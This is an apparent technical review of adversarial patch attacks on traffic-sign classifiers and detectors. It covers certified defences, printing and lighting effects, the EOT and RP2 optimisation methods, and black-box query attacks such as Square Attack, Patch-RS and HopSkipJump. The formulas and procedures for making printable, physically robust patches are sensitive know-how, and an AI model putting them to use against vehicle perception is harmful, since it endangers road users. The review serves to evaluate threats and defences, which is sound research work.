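1. Prepare a set of square masks, 36 by default, such that a patch of the assumed size will disappear completely behind at least one of them, wherever it lies.
2. Classify 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask applied. If all the labels agree, return that label.
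3. If they disagree, take each copy whose label differs from the majority, keep its mask and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all these two-mask copies receive the same label as the dissenting copy, return that label.
4. If no dissenting label passes this test, return the majority label.

The proof requires the model to label the clean picture correctly under every combination of two masks. With 36 masks there are 630 pairs, plus 36 cases where the two masks coincide, so the model has to be right 666 times. If an attacker then adds a patch, one mask hides it entirely and restores the correct label, so the copies cannot all agree on a wrong label in step 2. A wrong dissenting label must come from a copy in which some of the patch is still visible. One of the second masks will hide the patch in that copy and restore the correct label, so the copy will not produce the unanimous agreement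 that step 3 requires. If the correct label is in the minority, the copy without a visible patch keeps that label under every second mask and passes.

Size enters through the masks. If neighbouring masks are s pixels apart, each must be at least

m = p + s − 1

pixels wide to be sure of covering a patch p pixels wide. The mask is therefore much larger than the patch, and the model has to recognise the object with two masks in place. The next table applies this formula to a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with 36 masks, and adds the certified accuracies that Xiang and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

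| Patch width | Patch as share of picture | Mask width | Most that two masks can hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2% | 64 pixels | 16% | 62.1% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 90 pixels | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 130 pixels | 65% | 20.5% |

Using more masks allows them to be closer together and therefore smaller, but evaluation takes longer. The full set of 36 took about 0.67 seconds per picture. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy against the 2% patch from 62.2% to 44.3%. Other approaches stop working at smaller patch sizes. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that two older defences could not certify any pictures once the patch was 96 pixels wide, close to a fifth of the picture.

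#### Certified accuracy today

*PatchCURE* (2023) extends the method by applying masks either to the picture or to the network's internal features. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four masks at a time and also reports its own measurements of PatchCURE. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masking and reports the highest figures. All the numbers below are for ImageNet.

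| Defence | Patch of 0.5% | Patch of 1% | Patch of 2% | Patch of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | – | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| PatchCURE | 63.5% | – | 53.4% | – |
| MRCert | 57.8% | – | 39.5% | – |
| CertMask | – | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

The CertMask figures may not provide the same guarantee. Its masks cover every possible patch position exactly six times. When the labels for the masked copies differ, the defence returns a label that appears exactly six times, assuming the patch is hidden in those copies. The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but they do not rule out a patch that fools the model in exactly six of the other copies. In that case, the rule would seem to return the wrong label.

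Road signs are harder to certify than the objects in ImageNet. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to pictures of 43 types of German road sign, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With two ordinarily trained classifiers, it certified 1.7% and 4.8% of the pictures. In the smaller classifier, a mask near the edge caused errors on about 3% of pictures, but each of the four masks over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. With the digits hidden, a speed limit of 30 looks the same as one of 50 or 80, and none of the 651 speed-limit pictures could be certified.

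Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs partly hidden by pairs of the defence's own masks, which raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. They also tested actual patches, which they computed against the undefended model and added only to image files. Against these patches, the better classifier with the defence was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the same type of classifier with ordinary training.

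The guarantee covers only a small patch on a real sign. On a 30-inch sign that fills the picture, the patch in this test would be less than 5 inches wide and have less than a quarter of the area of REAP's smallest patch. The 10-inch square on a 36-inch stop sign takes up about 8% of a tight crop, and PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet had already fallen to 46.1% for patches of that size.

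If the central symbol is the weak point, a road authority could in principle change it. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, searched for pictograms and colours that make signs harder to attack, including with patches covering about 5% of the picture. Combined with adversarial training, the new designs raised accuracy under attack by up to 25 percentage points over existing methods. People recognised signs optimised for one type of attack as well as standard signs, but recognised those optimised for the other type slightly less well. The improvement was measured rather than proven, and using the new designs would require replacing signs.

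#### What the guarantee leaves out

Most certified accuracies assume a single square patch whose maximum size the defender knows. The guarantee no longer holds if the patch is larger than the defender assumed, and certified accuracy falls gradually as the assumed size increases.

An attacker can also change the shape of the patch or split the same area between two patches. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, including long thin strips, certified accuracy on a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures fell from 68.2% to 49.8%. It was 45.8% against two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single square of 2%. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE certified no pictures against two patches 48 pixels wide, which together cover 9% of the picture. The most effective option in REAP was a pair of patches, and the scattered masks of GRAPHITE are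 even less like the single square that the proof covers.

The certificate is also limited once the system is in use, because it is computed on clean test pictures with known labels, which a camera on the road does not supply. Zhou and colleagues show that PatchCURE and its predecessors cannot certify a picture that already contains a successful patch, even when they return the correct label for it, so a car could not tell whether the guarantee covers the sign in front of it. Their own defence can certify 35.1% of successfully attacked ImageNet pictures when the patch is 16 pixels wide, and 24.8% when it is 32 pixels wide.

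Certified detection is easier to achieve because it only raises an alarm, instead of recovering the correct label. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, a detection defence called Minority Reports reached 74.3% against a patch covering 2% of the picture. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) still tests its alarms mainly against patches covering 2% to 2.4% of the picture, including on road signs. An attacker can also set off the alarm at will, which is a problem in a vehicle with no human driver to take over.

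All of these defences protect classifiers. For detectors, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) developed *ObjectSeeker*, a certified defence against a single patch that hides an object. It requires no knowledge of the patch's shape, size or location. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it improves certified robustness by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier methods and lowers performance on unaltered pictures by about 1%.

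### Whether anyone would notice

People can easily see patches of the sizes tested in REAP. A 10-inch square seen from 30 metres looks nearly as wide as the full moon. Hingun and colleagues expect patches of this size or larger to attract attention and so be less of a threat in practice, but they did not test this on people.

Studies with human participants show that appearance matters as well as size. In *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020), people looked for patches placed at the same spot in each picture. They reported a patch in 94% of pictures with the colourful patch of Brown and colleagues, 37% of pictures with a patch designed to blend in, and 12% of untouched pictures, so some of the 37% may be guesses. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) asked 130 people whether pictures looked natural. They judged 19% of pictures with a standard patch to be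 natural, compared with 81% of those with a change disguised as something ordinary, even though the disguised change had no size limit.

The lowest detection rate comes from *IAP* (2025), whose patches change the pixels only faintly. When 28 people with a background in machine learning saw an altered picture beside the original, they picked out the altered one 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for another method. The test used only image files, and a pattern that faint may not survive being printed and photographed.

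None of these three studies reproduces street conditions. The participants knew that some pictures might be fake and could examine each one, whereas a driver at 50 km/h covers the last 30 metres before a sign in about two seconds. But a printed patch stays up for days or weeks, and a single suspicious passer-by can report it. The studies measured how often people spot a patch, so their results are weak evidence of how long one would remain on a sign.

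Even people who see a sticker may not regard it as a danger, because if they can still read the sign easily, they have little reason to suspect that the car cannot. In *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, Garcia, Mishler and colleagues studied a tampered stop sign and found that participants were more confident than expected that the car's AI would still recognise it. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues describe earlier research in which drivers overestimated automated systems and were unaware that such attacks could affect them.

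## Whether the patch survives printing, distance and light

A patch that is large enough and in a reachable place still works only if enough of its pattern remains in the image the model receives. Each step between the patch's digital file and the model damages the pattern differently.

### From the file to the model's input

Printing introduces colour errors that vary between prints. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found significant colour errors even in the best commercial colour 3D printing. Gloss causes a separate problem, because a shiny surface partly reflects its surroundings, and from some angles the camera records the sun or sky instead of the ink. Schack and colleagues, who compared printed patches with pasted ones, tested only ordinary paper.

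People place the pattern slightly out of position, which Eykholt and colleagues suspect weakened one of their sticker designs. A patch also looks narrower from the side, and at 60° it appears half as wide as from the front. The printed patch that Schack and colleagues tested still worked at tilts of up to about 40°. It stopped working when they rotated it more than 20° in its own plane, but few road signs are rotated that far.

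Distance removes fine detail because each camera pixel averages the light that falls on it, and blur from the lens or from motion removes it too. When Schack and colleagues blurred pictures on a computer, the patch worked only if enough detail remained. Cutting the number of colours from more than 50,000 to a few hundred weakened the patch only slightly. A pattern of large blocks should therefore work from further away than one of fine speckle.

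Light produced the largest gap between printed and pasted patches. Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure and brightened the room until parts of the picture reached the maximum pixel value and lost their detail. The printed patch then stopped working, while the pasted one worked at every brightness. Dimming the room made little difference. The printed patch also failed under coloured light from blue to magenta. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate the lamp's effect on the image files, but the imitation was poor. In one comparison, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 under the imitation, so a test on files alone would have greatly overstated the attack's effectiveness.

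The camera's software then fills in missing colour values, removes noise, and sharpens and compresses the image, and each camera model does this differently. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, cite research in which differences between cameras strongly affected how reliably a patch worked.

Finally, the software resizes the picture to fit the model, which can undo a faint pattern. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier Inception v3 labelled it a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat".

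### The case that moving cameras defeat the attack

Athalye was responding to a claim that Lu, Sibai and colleagues had made the week before, in July 2017, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They argued that a car approaching a sign sees it at so many sizes and angles that an altered sign would fool the detector only briefly. The car could then take a majority vote over recent frames and still stop.

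Researchers photographed stop signs from a car, altered 100 of the pictures with three standard digital attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. They had white-box access to the target detector, YOLO. For the fast gradient sign method, they allowed changes of up to 51 of the 255 colour steps, far more than usual, to make the attack more likely to succeed.

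| Printed sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| The same method in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS (a search for a small but effective change) | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks survived printing and roughly halved the detection rate from half a metre. From 1.5 metres, the detector found the altered signs at least as often as the unaltered ones, but it already missed 72 of the 100 unaltered signs, so an attack had little room to lower the rate.

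Lu and colleagues also made larger prints, though still smaller than a real stop sign. They fixed these to a real sign and drove towards it with a webcam on the windscreen. The detector rarely made a mistake. In one run it labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames, which the researchers attribute to ordinary detection error.

None of the three attacks accounted for more than one view. The experiments therefore show that ordinary digital attacks fail from a moving car, but they leave open whether an attack designed for many views would also fail. Lu and colleagues raise that question at the end of their paper.

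### Expectation over transformation

Athalye's answer was to include the changes of view in the optimisation. The method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Brown and colleagues also used for their toaster sticker. In its general form, the attacker looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

E[log P(y\* | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here y\* is the label the attacker wants, x is the original, and t is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen set T, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or a complete 3D rendering. E averages over these random draws. d measures how different the altered version x′ and the original look after the transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At each step the attacker draws a batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each of them and moves x′ in the average direction.

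A small example with ten equally likely views shows the effect of averaging. The score is the natural logarithm of the model's confidence in the attacker's label, so a higher score is better for the attacker. The example omits the term for visual difference.

| Patch | Confidence in the attacker's label | Score in view 1 | Average score | Views in which it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 in view 1, 0.01 in the other nine | −0.01 | −4.15 | 1 |
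| B | 0.60 in all ten | −0.51 | −0.51 | 10 |
| C | 0.95 in views 1 to 9, 0.001 in view 10 | −0.05 | −0.74 | 9 |
| D | 0.49 in all ten, with the correct label at 0.51 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |

An attacker who optimises for view 1 alone will choose patch A, which fails in the other nine views. Averaging over all ten views leads the attacker to choose patch B instead, which succeeds in every view, though less convincingly than patch A does in view 1.

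A patch can have a higher average score than another and still succeed less often. Patch D never succeeds, yet it scores slightly higher than patch C, which succeeds in nine views out of ten. In C's one failed view the confidence is near zero, and the logarithm of that confidence is a large negative number that lowers C's average. A test report should therefore give the transform-robustness, the share of simulated conditions in which the attack succeeds.

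Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT in simulation. They altered 1,000 pictures to make Inception v3 give each one a randomly chosen label, and on average it did so in 96.4% of random views. For 200 rendered 3D objects, the figure was 83.4%. They then 3D-printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it.

| Printed object | Attacker's label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
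|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, to be labelled a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, to be labelled an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

This result showed that an attack can survive a change of viewpoint, but it did not reproduce the conditions of a moving car. The simulated views of the printed objects covered every rotation and a brightness range from half to double, but the camera's distance varied by only 20%. When a car approaches a sign from 30 metres to 10 metres, the distance changes by a factor of three. Athalye and colleagues state that EOT does not guarantee an attack will work outside the chosen set of transformations, and that a wider set generally requires a more visible change.

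### Keeping the pattern printable

EOT can also deal with printing errors. Athalye and colleagues scaled each colour channel at random by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, so that the pattern would work even if the colours came out wrong. The alternative is to keep the pattern to colours that the printer can reproduce. The non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues took from earlier work on adversarial spectacle frames, measures how far a pattern departs from them:

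NPS = Σ (over p̂ in R) Π (over p in P) |p̂ − p|.

R is the set of distinct colours in the pattern, P is the set of colours the printer can produce, and |p̂ − p| is the distance between two colours. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies together the distances between that colour and every printable colour. If the colour exactly matches a printable one, that distance is zero, so the product is zero. The formula then adds up the products for all the colours in the pattern.

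With a palette of three printable colours, a pattern colour at distances of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 from them adds nothing to the score. A colour at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 adds 0.04, and a colour at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 adds 0.16.

The size of the palette affects the score. A colour at a distance of 0.5 from each of 30 printable colours adds only about a billionth to the score, even though it is no closer to a printable colour than it would be with a palette of three at the same distance. Scores from studies with different palettes are therefore not comparable. The score also does not measure how the print will look under a street lamp.

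Woo and Lee penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels (total variation), which makes the pattern smoother. In tests on image files, one of their patches lowered the detector's confidence by 33% without this penalty, 81% with a moderate penalty and 47% with a very strong one. The very strong penalty reduced the pattern to nearly a single colour.

### RP2 as a worked case

Eykholt and colleagues combined a mask, the printability score and varied viewing conditions in one algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). It looks for the change δ that minimises

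λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)].

The first term keeps the change small within the mask M, and λ sets that term's weight. The second term is the non-printability score. In the third, xᵢ is one picture of the sign from a varied collection, f is the classifier, and J is the error measured against the attacker's label y\*, so J is low when the classifier is close to giving that label. Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in xᵢ.

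The method of Eykholt and colleagues differs from EOT as Athalye and colleagues applied it mainly in using photographs of real objects. Eykholt and colleagues photographed signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then added artificial crops and brightness changes. They argue that purely synthetic transformations can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues object that taking and preparing so many photographs is laborious, and that the method does not extend easily to three-dimensional objects.

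To find the mask, Eykholt and colleagues first let the change cover the whole sign and penalised the sum of its absolute values (the L1 norm), which concentrated it in the few places where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then drew a mask over those places in the shape of graffiti or abstract blocks, and recomputed the pattern inside it with a penalty on squared size (the L2 norm).

They tested two sign classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away, at angles of up to 60°. In the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a phone mounted in a car, starting about 76 metres away and approaching at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label, which for stop signs was a speed limit.

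| Pattern | Classifier | Stationary positions | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | – |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
| Poster over a right-turn sign, with only the arrow altered | LISA-CNN | 11 of 15 | – |

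The clean signs were classified correctly throughout the LISA-CNN tests, so the patterns caused the errors. Distance weakened the attack less than Lu and colleagues had predicted. The graffiti stickers failed five times, all at three metres or less. LISA-CNN shrinks every sign to 32 by 32 pixels, which discards fine detail even at close range but preserves large stickers. On a coffee mug, by contrast, the attack failed in four of 14 photographs, all taken from the longer distances.

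The main weakness of these tests is that the researchers cropped the pictures by hand. When they cropped the abstract-sticker pictures less precisely, LISA-CNN gave the attacker's label in about 70% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in about 60%, although 90% and 100% of their answers, respectively, were still wrong. Gilmer and colleagues also call the altered signs "far from subtle".

### From classifiers to detectors

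Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied next, objecting mainly to hand cropping. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), they ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's own videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The researchers give no detection rates and consider the effect too strong to need a significance test.

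They attribute the result to how a detector works. Cropping the sign tightly and resizing it to a standard format removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the classifier processes the image. A detector rarely places its box exactly, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position each time. It also processes more pixels of the sign and some of the surroundings.

These are good reasons to distrust tests on cropped signs. But the RP2 patterns were computed for two small classifiers, so running them on YOLO was a transfer attack. Its failure does not show that a pattern computed for YOLO would also fail. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced one.

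Within two months, the RP2 team reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) that an extended version of its algorithm could fool YOLO with either a full sign or stickers. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) then measured the attack by counting the video frames in which YOLO v2 missed the stop sign.

| Pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
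| Poster | 202 of 236 frames (86%) | 156 of 215 frames (73%) |
| Stickers | 210 of 247 frames (85%) | 146 of 230 frames (63%) |

A majority vote over all the frames would have missed the sign in all of these tests. A rule that accepts a sign after a few detections might have caught it, since the detector still found the sign with stickers in 84 outdoor frames.

The critics also succeeded in attacking detectors. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each and used 12 of the videos to compute a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average confidence in the sign. Three such patterns worked reliably when inserted into videos digitally. When the patterns were printed, stuck to a 30-inch sign and filmed from a passing car, two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which was much more extreme,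 kept the detector from finding the sign, though the sign's poor contrast with a tree behind it may have helped.

*ShapeShifter* (2018), which describes another attack on Faster R-CNN, says that a person would probably notice its changes and might even guess their purpose. By spring 2018, these attacks had shown that a moving camera does not protect a detector from an attacker with white-box access. Only part of the original objection still holds. Patterns made for a single view fail on the road, and patterns that do work there are usually easy to see.

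### Two physical tests from 2026

Researchers still use RP2 to test defences. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (August 2026), MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph speed limit sign, covering about 19% of it. They photographed the sign from 76, 203, 292 and 458 centimetres and gave the pictures to four classifiers. The classifiers were right in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training, and in 12 of 16 with the defence, which trains them to match pictures of signs to written descriptions.

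The sample is very small, and its 16 answers are not independent because they come from one sign and four photographs. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 18% to 61% without the defence and from 51% to 90% with it. The paper reports no results for the clean sign from the same positions, so some of the ten errors may not be caused by the patch.

The improvement of 37.5 percentage points is also much larger than MohajerAnsari and colleagues found on image files, where the defence raised accuracy against RP2 patches by 2 to 8 points, depending on the classifier and the set of signs. The image-file test was larger, so it is the better guide to the size of the benefit. The study suggests that a printed patch can transfer between models, since the researchers computed their attacks on models other than the ones they tested, but the camera was never more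 than five metres from the sign.

Woo and Lee tested two ways to attack a detector that finds cars in aerial images. One was a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, and the other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, around the car. In image files, the strips lowered the detector's confidence by 85.5% and the roof patch by 72.6%. In the field, where cameras filmed printed patches from about 40 metres above a side street and 60 metres above a car park, the roof patch lowered confidence more than the strips did.

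| Place | Patch | Confidence left, compared with the same detector without a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Side street | Roof | 20% to 34% |
| Side street | Strips | 43% and 75% |
| Car park | Roof | 21%, 51% and 75% |

Woo and Lee's explanation is that a roof patch stays in place on the car, whereas strips on the ground must be aligned exactly. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for a reversal. The strips have only two field results, both for parked cars in sunlight. In the image files, the roof patch already lowered the detector's mean average precision slightly more than the strips did, from 56.2% to 6.0%, compared with 7.5% for the strips. Even a random roof patch lowered it to 20.0%, and the field results include no random patch for comparison.

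The field recordings, 7,351 frames of three cars, may not be new. The table that reports them cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, a 2022 study. An earlier abstract by Woo and Lee, in *Evaluating Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detectors in Satellite Aerial Imegery*, also describes their work as a reproduction of one of the first such studies. The two papers therefore should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

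Woo and Lee also added simulated rain, fog and snow to the optimisation, and concluded that it didn't help. Patches made with simulated weather caused a smaller loss of confidence, their main measure, even when the test pictures had weather effects too. But these patches were stronger in every comparison by mean average precision, so whether simulated weather helps depends on which measure matters to the tester.

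### Photographs, rendering and simulators

Field tests are slow, and nobody can repeat one exactly, because the light changes and the car never takes quite the same path. Woo and Lee could not pair each frame showing the patch with a matching frame without it, so they compared averages. Any difference between those averages could reflect changes in light or viewpoint as well as the effect of the patch. Researchers therefore use three substitutes for field tests.

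Photographs of a printed patch include the errors of a real printer, lens and camera. But they cover few conditions, with only four pictures of the speed limit sign, for example, and a still photograph leaves out motion blur. They are most useful when the same camera also photographs the clean sign from every position.

Rendering a patch onto existing photographs, as REAP does, provides thousands of real backgrounds, but a patch that does not match the photograph's lighting can seem more effective than it is. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing* addresses this mismatch by adjusting the patch's appearance to suit each background while the attack is being computed.

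A simulator generates the entire scene, so the tester can change one condition at a time and compare identical views with and without the patch. *Padetbench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used simulation to compare 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors in more than 8,000 evaluations. No field team could run that many, and simulation tests every attack under the same conditions. But a simulator has to model light, materials and camera processing, which Schack and colleagues could not reproduce even for one lamp in one room.

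When the same patch was tested both digitally and physically, the digital version was usually stronger. A patch that fails in a well-made simulation is therefore unlikely to work on the street, but one that succeeds in simulation still needs a printed test. Digital tests are less reliable for ranking patches, since Woo and Lee's roof patch came second in image files on their main measure but first in the field.

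## How many queries the attack needs

Researchers with white-box access made most of the patterns that still worked when printed and viewed from a distance. EOT and RP2 both use the model's gradient, which gives the effect of each colour value on the output. An attacker who can only submit images and see the outputs has to find these effects by trial, and each query reveals the effect of a single change.

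The most direct way to estimate the gradient is finite differences, which means raising and lowering one colour value at a time and recording how the model's confidence changes. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so one gradient estimate requires 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries. An attack usually needs a new estimate at every step.

### Estimating the gradient from random changes

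Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut the cost by changing all the colour values at once. Their method, a form of evolution strategies, estimates the gradient as

g = (1 / σn) · Σ δᵢ · F(x + σδᵢ), summed over i = 1 to n,

where x is the current picture and F is the model's confidence in the label the attacker wants. Each δᵢ is a pattern of random noise over the whole picture, σ sets its strength, and n is the number of patterns and therefore of queries. A pattern that raises the confidence gets more weight in the sum. The patterns come in opposite pairs, so if the confidence is 0.203 with a pattern added and 0.199 with it subtracted, the difference of 0.004 moves the estimate slightly towards that pattern.

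With n = 50, one step takes 50 queries, about a ten-thousandth of the number needed to test every value. The estimate is very rough because 50 queries test only 25 independent directions out of 268,203, which on average capture about 1% of the gradient's length. The attack can still succeed by taking many steps. When every colour value could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13 on a scale from 0 to 255), the targeted attack took a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

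Ilyas and colleagues repeated the attack with less and less information from the model.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence for every label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its confidence | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the last case there is no confidence to measure, so the attack adds random noise to the picture 50 times and uses how often the attacker's label still ranks first as a substitute. Each of the 50 values in a step therefore takes 50 queries, for a total of 2,500 per step.

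The method also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial product that returned scores for only some labels. The researchers had no full list of its possible labels, but they still made it classify a photograph of skiers as a dog, although they had to allow changes to the image twice as large as in their other tests.

### Random search

An attacker with score access can also work without estimating a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by adding faint vertical stripes to the picture. It then picks a random square, shifts its colours as far as the cap allows, and queries the model. It keeps the change if the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score has shrunk, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller over the search. Squares work well because the first layers of most image models respond to small square neighbourhoods.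 In one test on ResNet-50, squares with a single colour shift took 73 queries on average, while changing the same number of scattered pixels independently took 401.

With the same cap of 0.05, and when any wrong label counted as success, Square Attack needed an average of 31 queries on VGG-16, 73 on ResNet-50 and 197 on Inception v3. It failed on at most 0.3% of pictures. The median on VGG-16 was one query, so the opening stripes alone fooled the model on at least half the pictures.

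These low counts depend on being able to change the whole picture. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) applies random search to a square patch. Its patch attack, Patch-RS, tries either moving the patch or changing a block of colour inside it, and keeps the change if it helps. The pixels in the patch can be any colour. The table shows results for Patch-RS on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and the query counts include failed attempts.

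| Goal and model | Patch | Query limit | Success | Mean queries | Median queries | White-box success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, VGG-16 | 0.8% of picture | 10,000 | 87.8% | 2,160 | 429 | 98.3% |
| Any wrong label, ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 10,000 | 79.5% | 2,808 | 438 | 82.2% |
| Chosen label, VGG-16 | 3.2% | 50,000 | 72.7% | 22,912 | 14,407 | 99.4% |
| Chosen label, ResNet-50 | 3.2% | 50,000 | 55.6% | 30,290 | 34,775 | 94.8% |

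On ResNet-50, the median attack needed 11 queries when it could make faint changes anywhere in the image, and 438 when it was limited to a small patch. Forcing the model to output a chosen label took far more queries, even with a patch four times the area.

Each of these patches fits only one picture, so it is useless on a road. Croce and colleagues also built universal patches, which cover 5% of any picture and are meant to make the model give it a chosen label. They scored each candidate patch on 30 training pictures at random positions and replaced those pictures at intervals. With a budget of 100,000 queries, the patches succeeded on 70.8% of new pictures. These patches are closer to something an attacker could print, though the test used only image files. If the budget counts each batch of 30 pictures as one query, the model had to process up to three million pictures.

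### Searching with labels alone

Under hard-label access, random search has almost nothing to go on unless the picture lies on the decision boundary, where the model is about to switch from one label to another and even a tiny change can tip it either way. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, therefore keep returning to that boundary:

1. Start with a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as the original buried in noise. For a targeted attack, start with a picture of the class the attacker wants.
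2. Mix it with the original and halve the interval repeatedly until the mixture lies just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. Send many slightly different versions of this mixture and note for each whether the model is still wrong.
4. Use the answers to estimate which direction leads away from the correct label, take a step that way, and return to step 2.

The estimate in step 4 is

g = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b, summed over b = 1 to B,

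where x is the mixture, each u_b is a random direction, δ is a small distance, and φ is 1 if the model is still wrong and −1 if it is right. It resembles the formula of Ilyas and colleagues, with a yes or no in place of the confidence. A confidence shows how much a change helped, whereas φ shows only which side of the boundary the picture fell on, so the attacker has to average more answers to get an equally good direction.

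The attack uses B queries to estimate the direction in each round. B is 100 in the first round and grows in proportion to the square root of the round number, reaching 500 in round 25. By then the direction estimates alone have used about 8,600 queries.

When any wrong label would do, HopSkipJump's largest change to any colour value on ResNet-50 had a median of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. Square Attack, which also sees the model's scores, needed an average of 73 queries to fool the same type of model with no change above 0.05. When HopSkipJump had to produce a chosen label, its median was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries. HopSkipJump spreads its changes over the whole picture, so its figures don't include the extra queries needed to confine them to a sticker.

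### STROKE: thin bars in place of a patch

The newer attack in *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) needs fewer queries than Patch-RS at a similar size. It draws short coloured bars on the picture, one or two pixels wide and up to 24 pixels long in the main tests. For each new bar, it tries 25 random positions, angles and colours and keeps the best. Once the bars cover enough of the picture, it stops adding them and instead removes one at a time and tries 25 replacements, accepting only those that improve the result.

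The comparison includes Patch-RS and a more elaborate method from *IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), which searches for the shape, location, number and content of its patches together. All three attacks use the model's scores. Each cell gives the percentage success rate with a limit of 5,000 queries, then 10,000. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer type of network than the other two.

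| Model | Attack | Any wrong label, 1% area | Any wrong label, 2% area | Chosen label, 1% area | Chosen label, 2% area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | STROKE | 90.0 / 92.8 | 96.8 / 98.4 | 20.2 / 31.8 | 27.2 / 43.0 |
| ResNet-50 | IMPACT | 87.2 / 90.0 | 94.2 / 96.4 | 24.6 / 38.4 | 38.4 / 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Patch-RS | 82.4 / 88.2 | 89.8 / 93.6 | 7.6 / 10.8 | 12.2 / 20.0 |
| VGG-16 | STROKE | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 57.6 / 71.8 | 67.8 / 80.0 |
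| VGG-16 | IMPACT | 92.8 / 94.6 | 94.2 / 95.2 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 34.6 / 35.4 |
| VGG-16 | Patch-RS | 88.6 / 92.4 | 92.8 / 94.4 | 10.8 / 16.6 | 15.6 / 30.8 |
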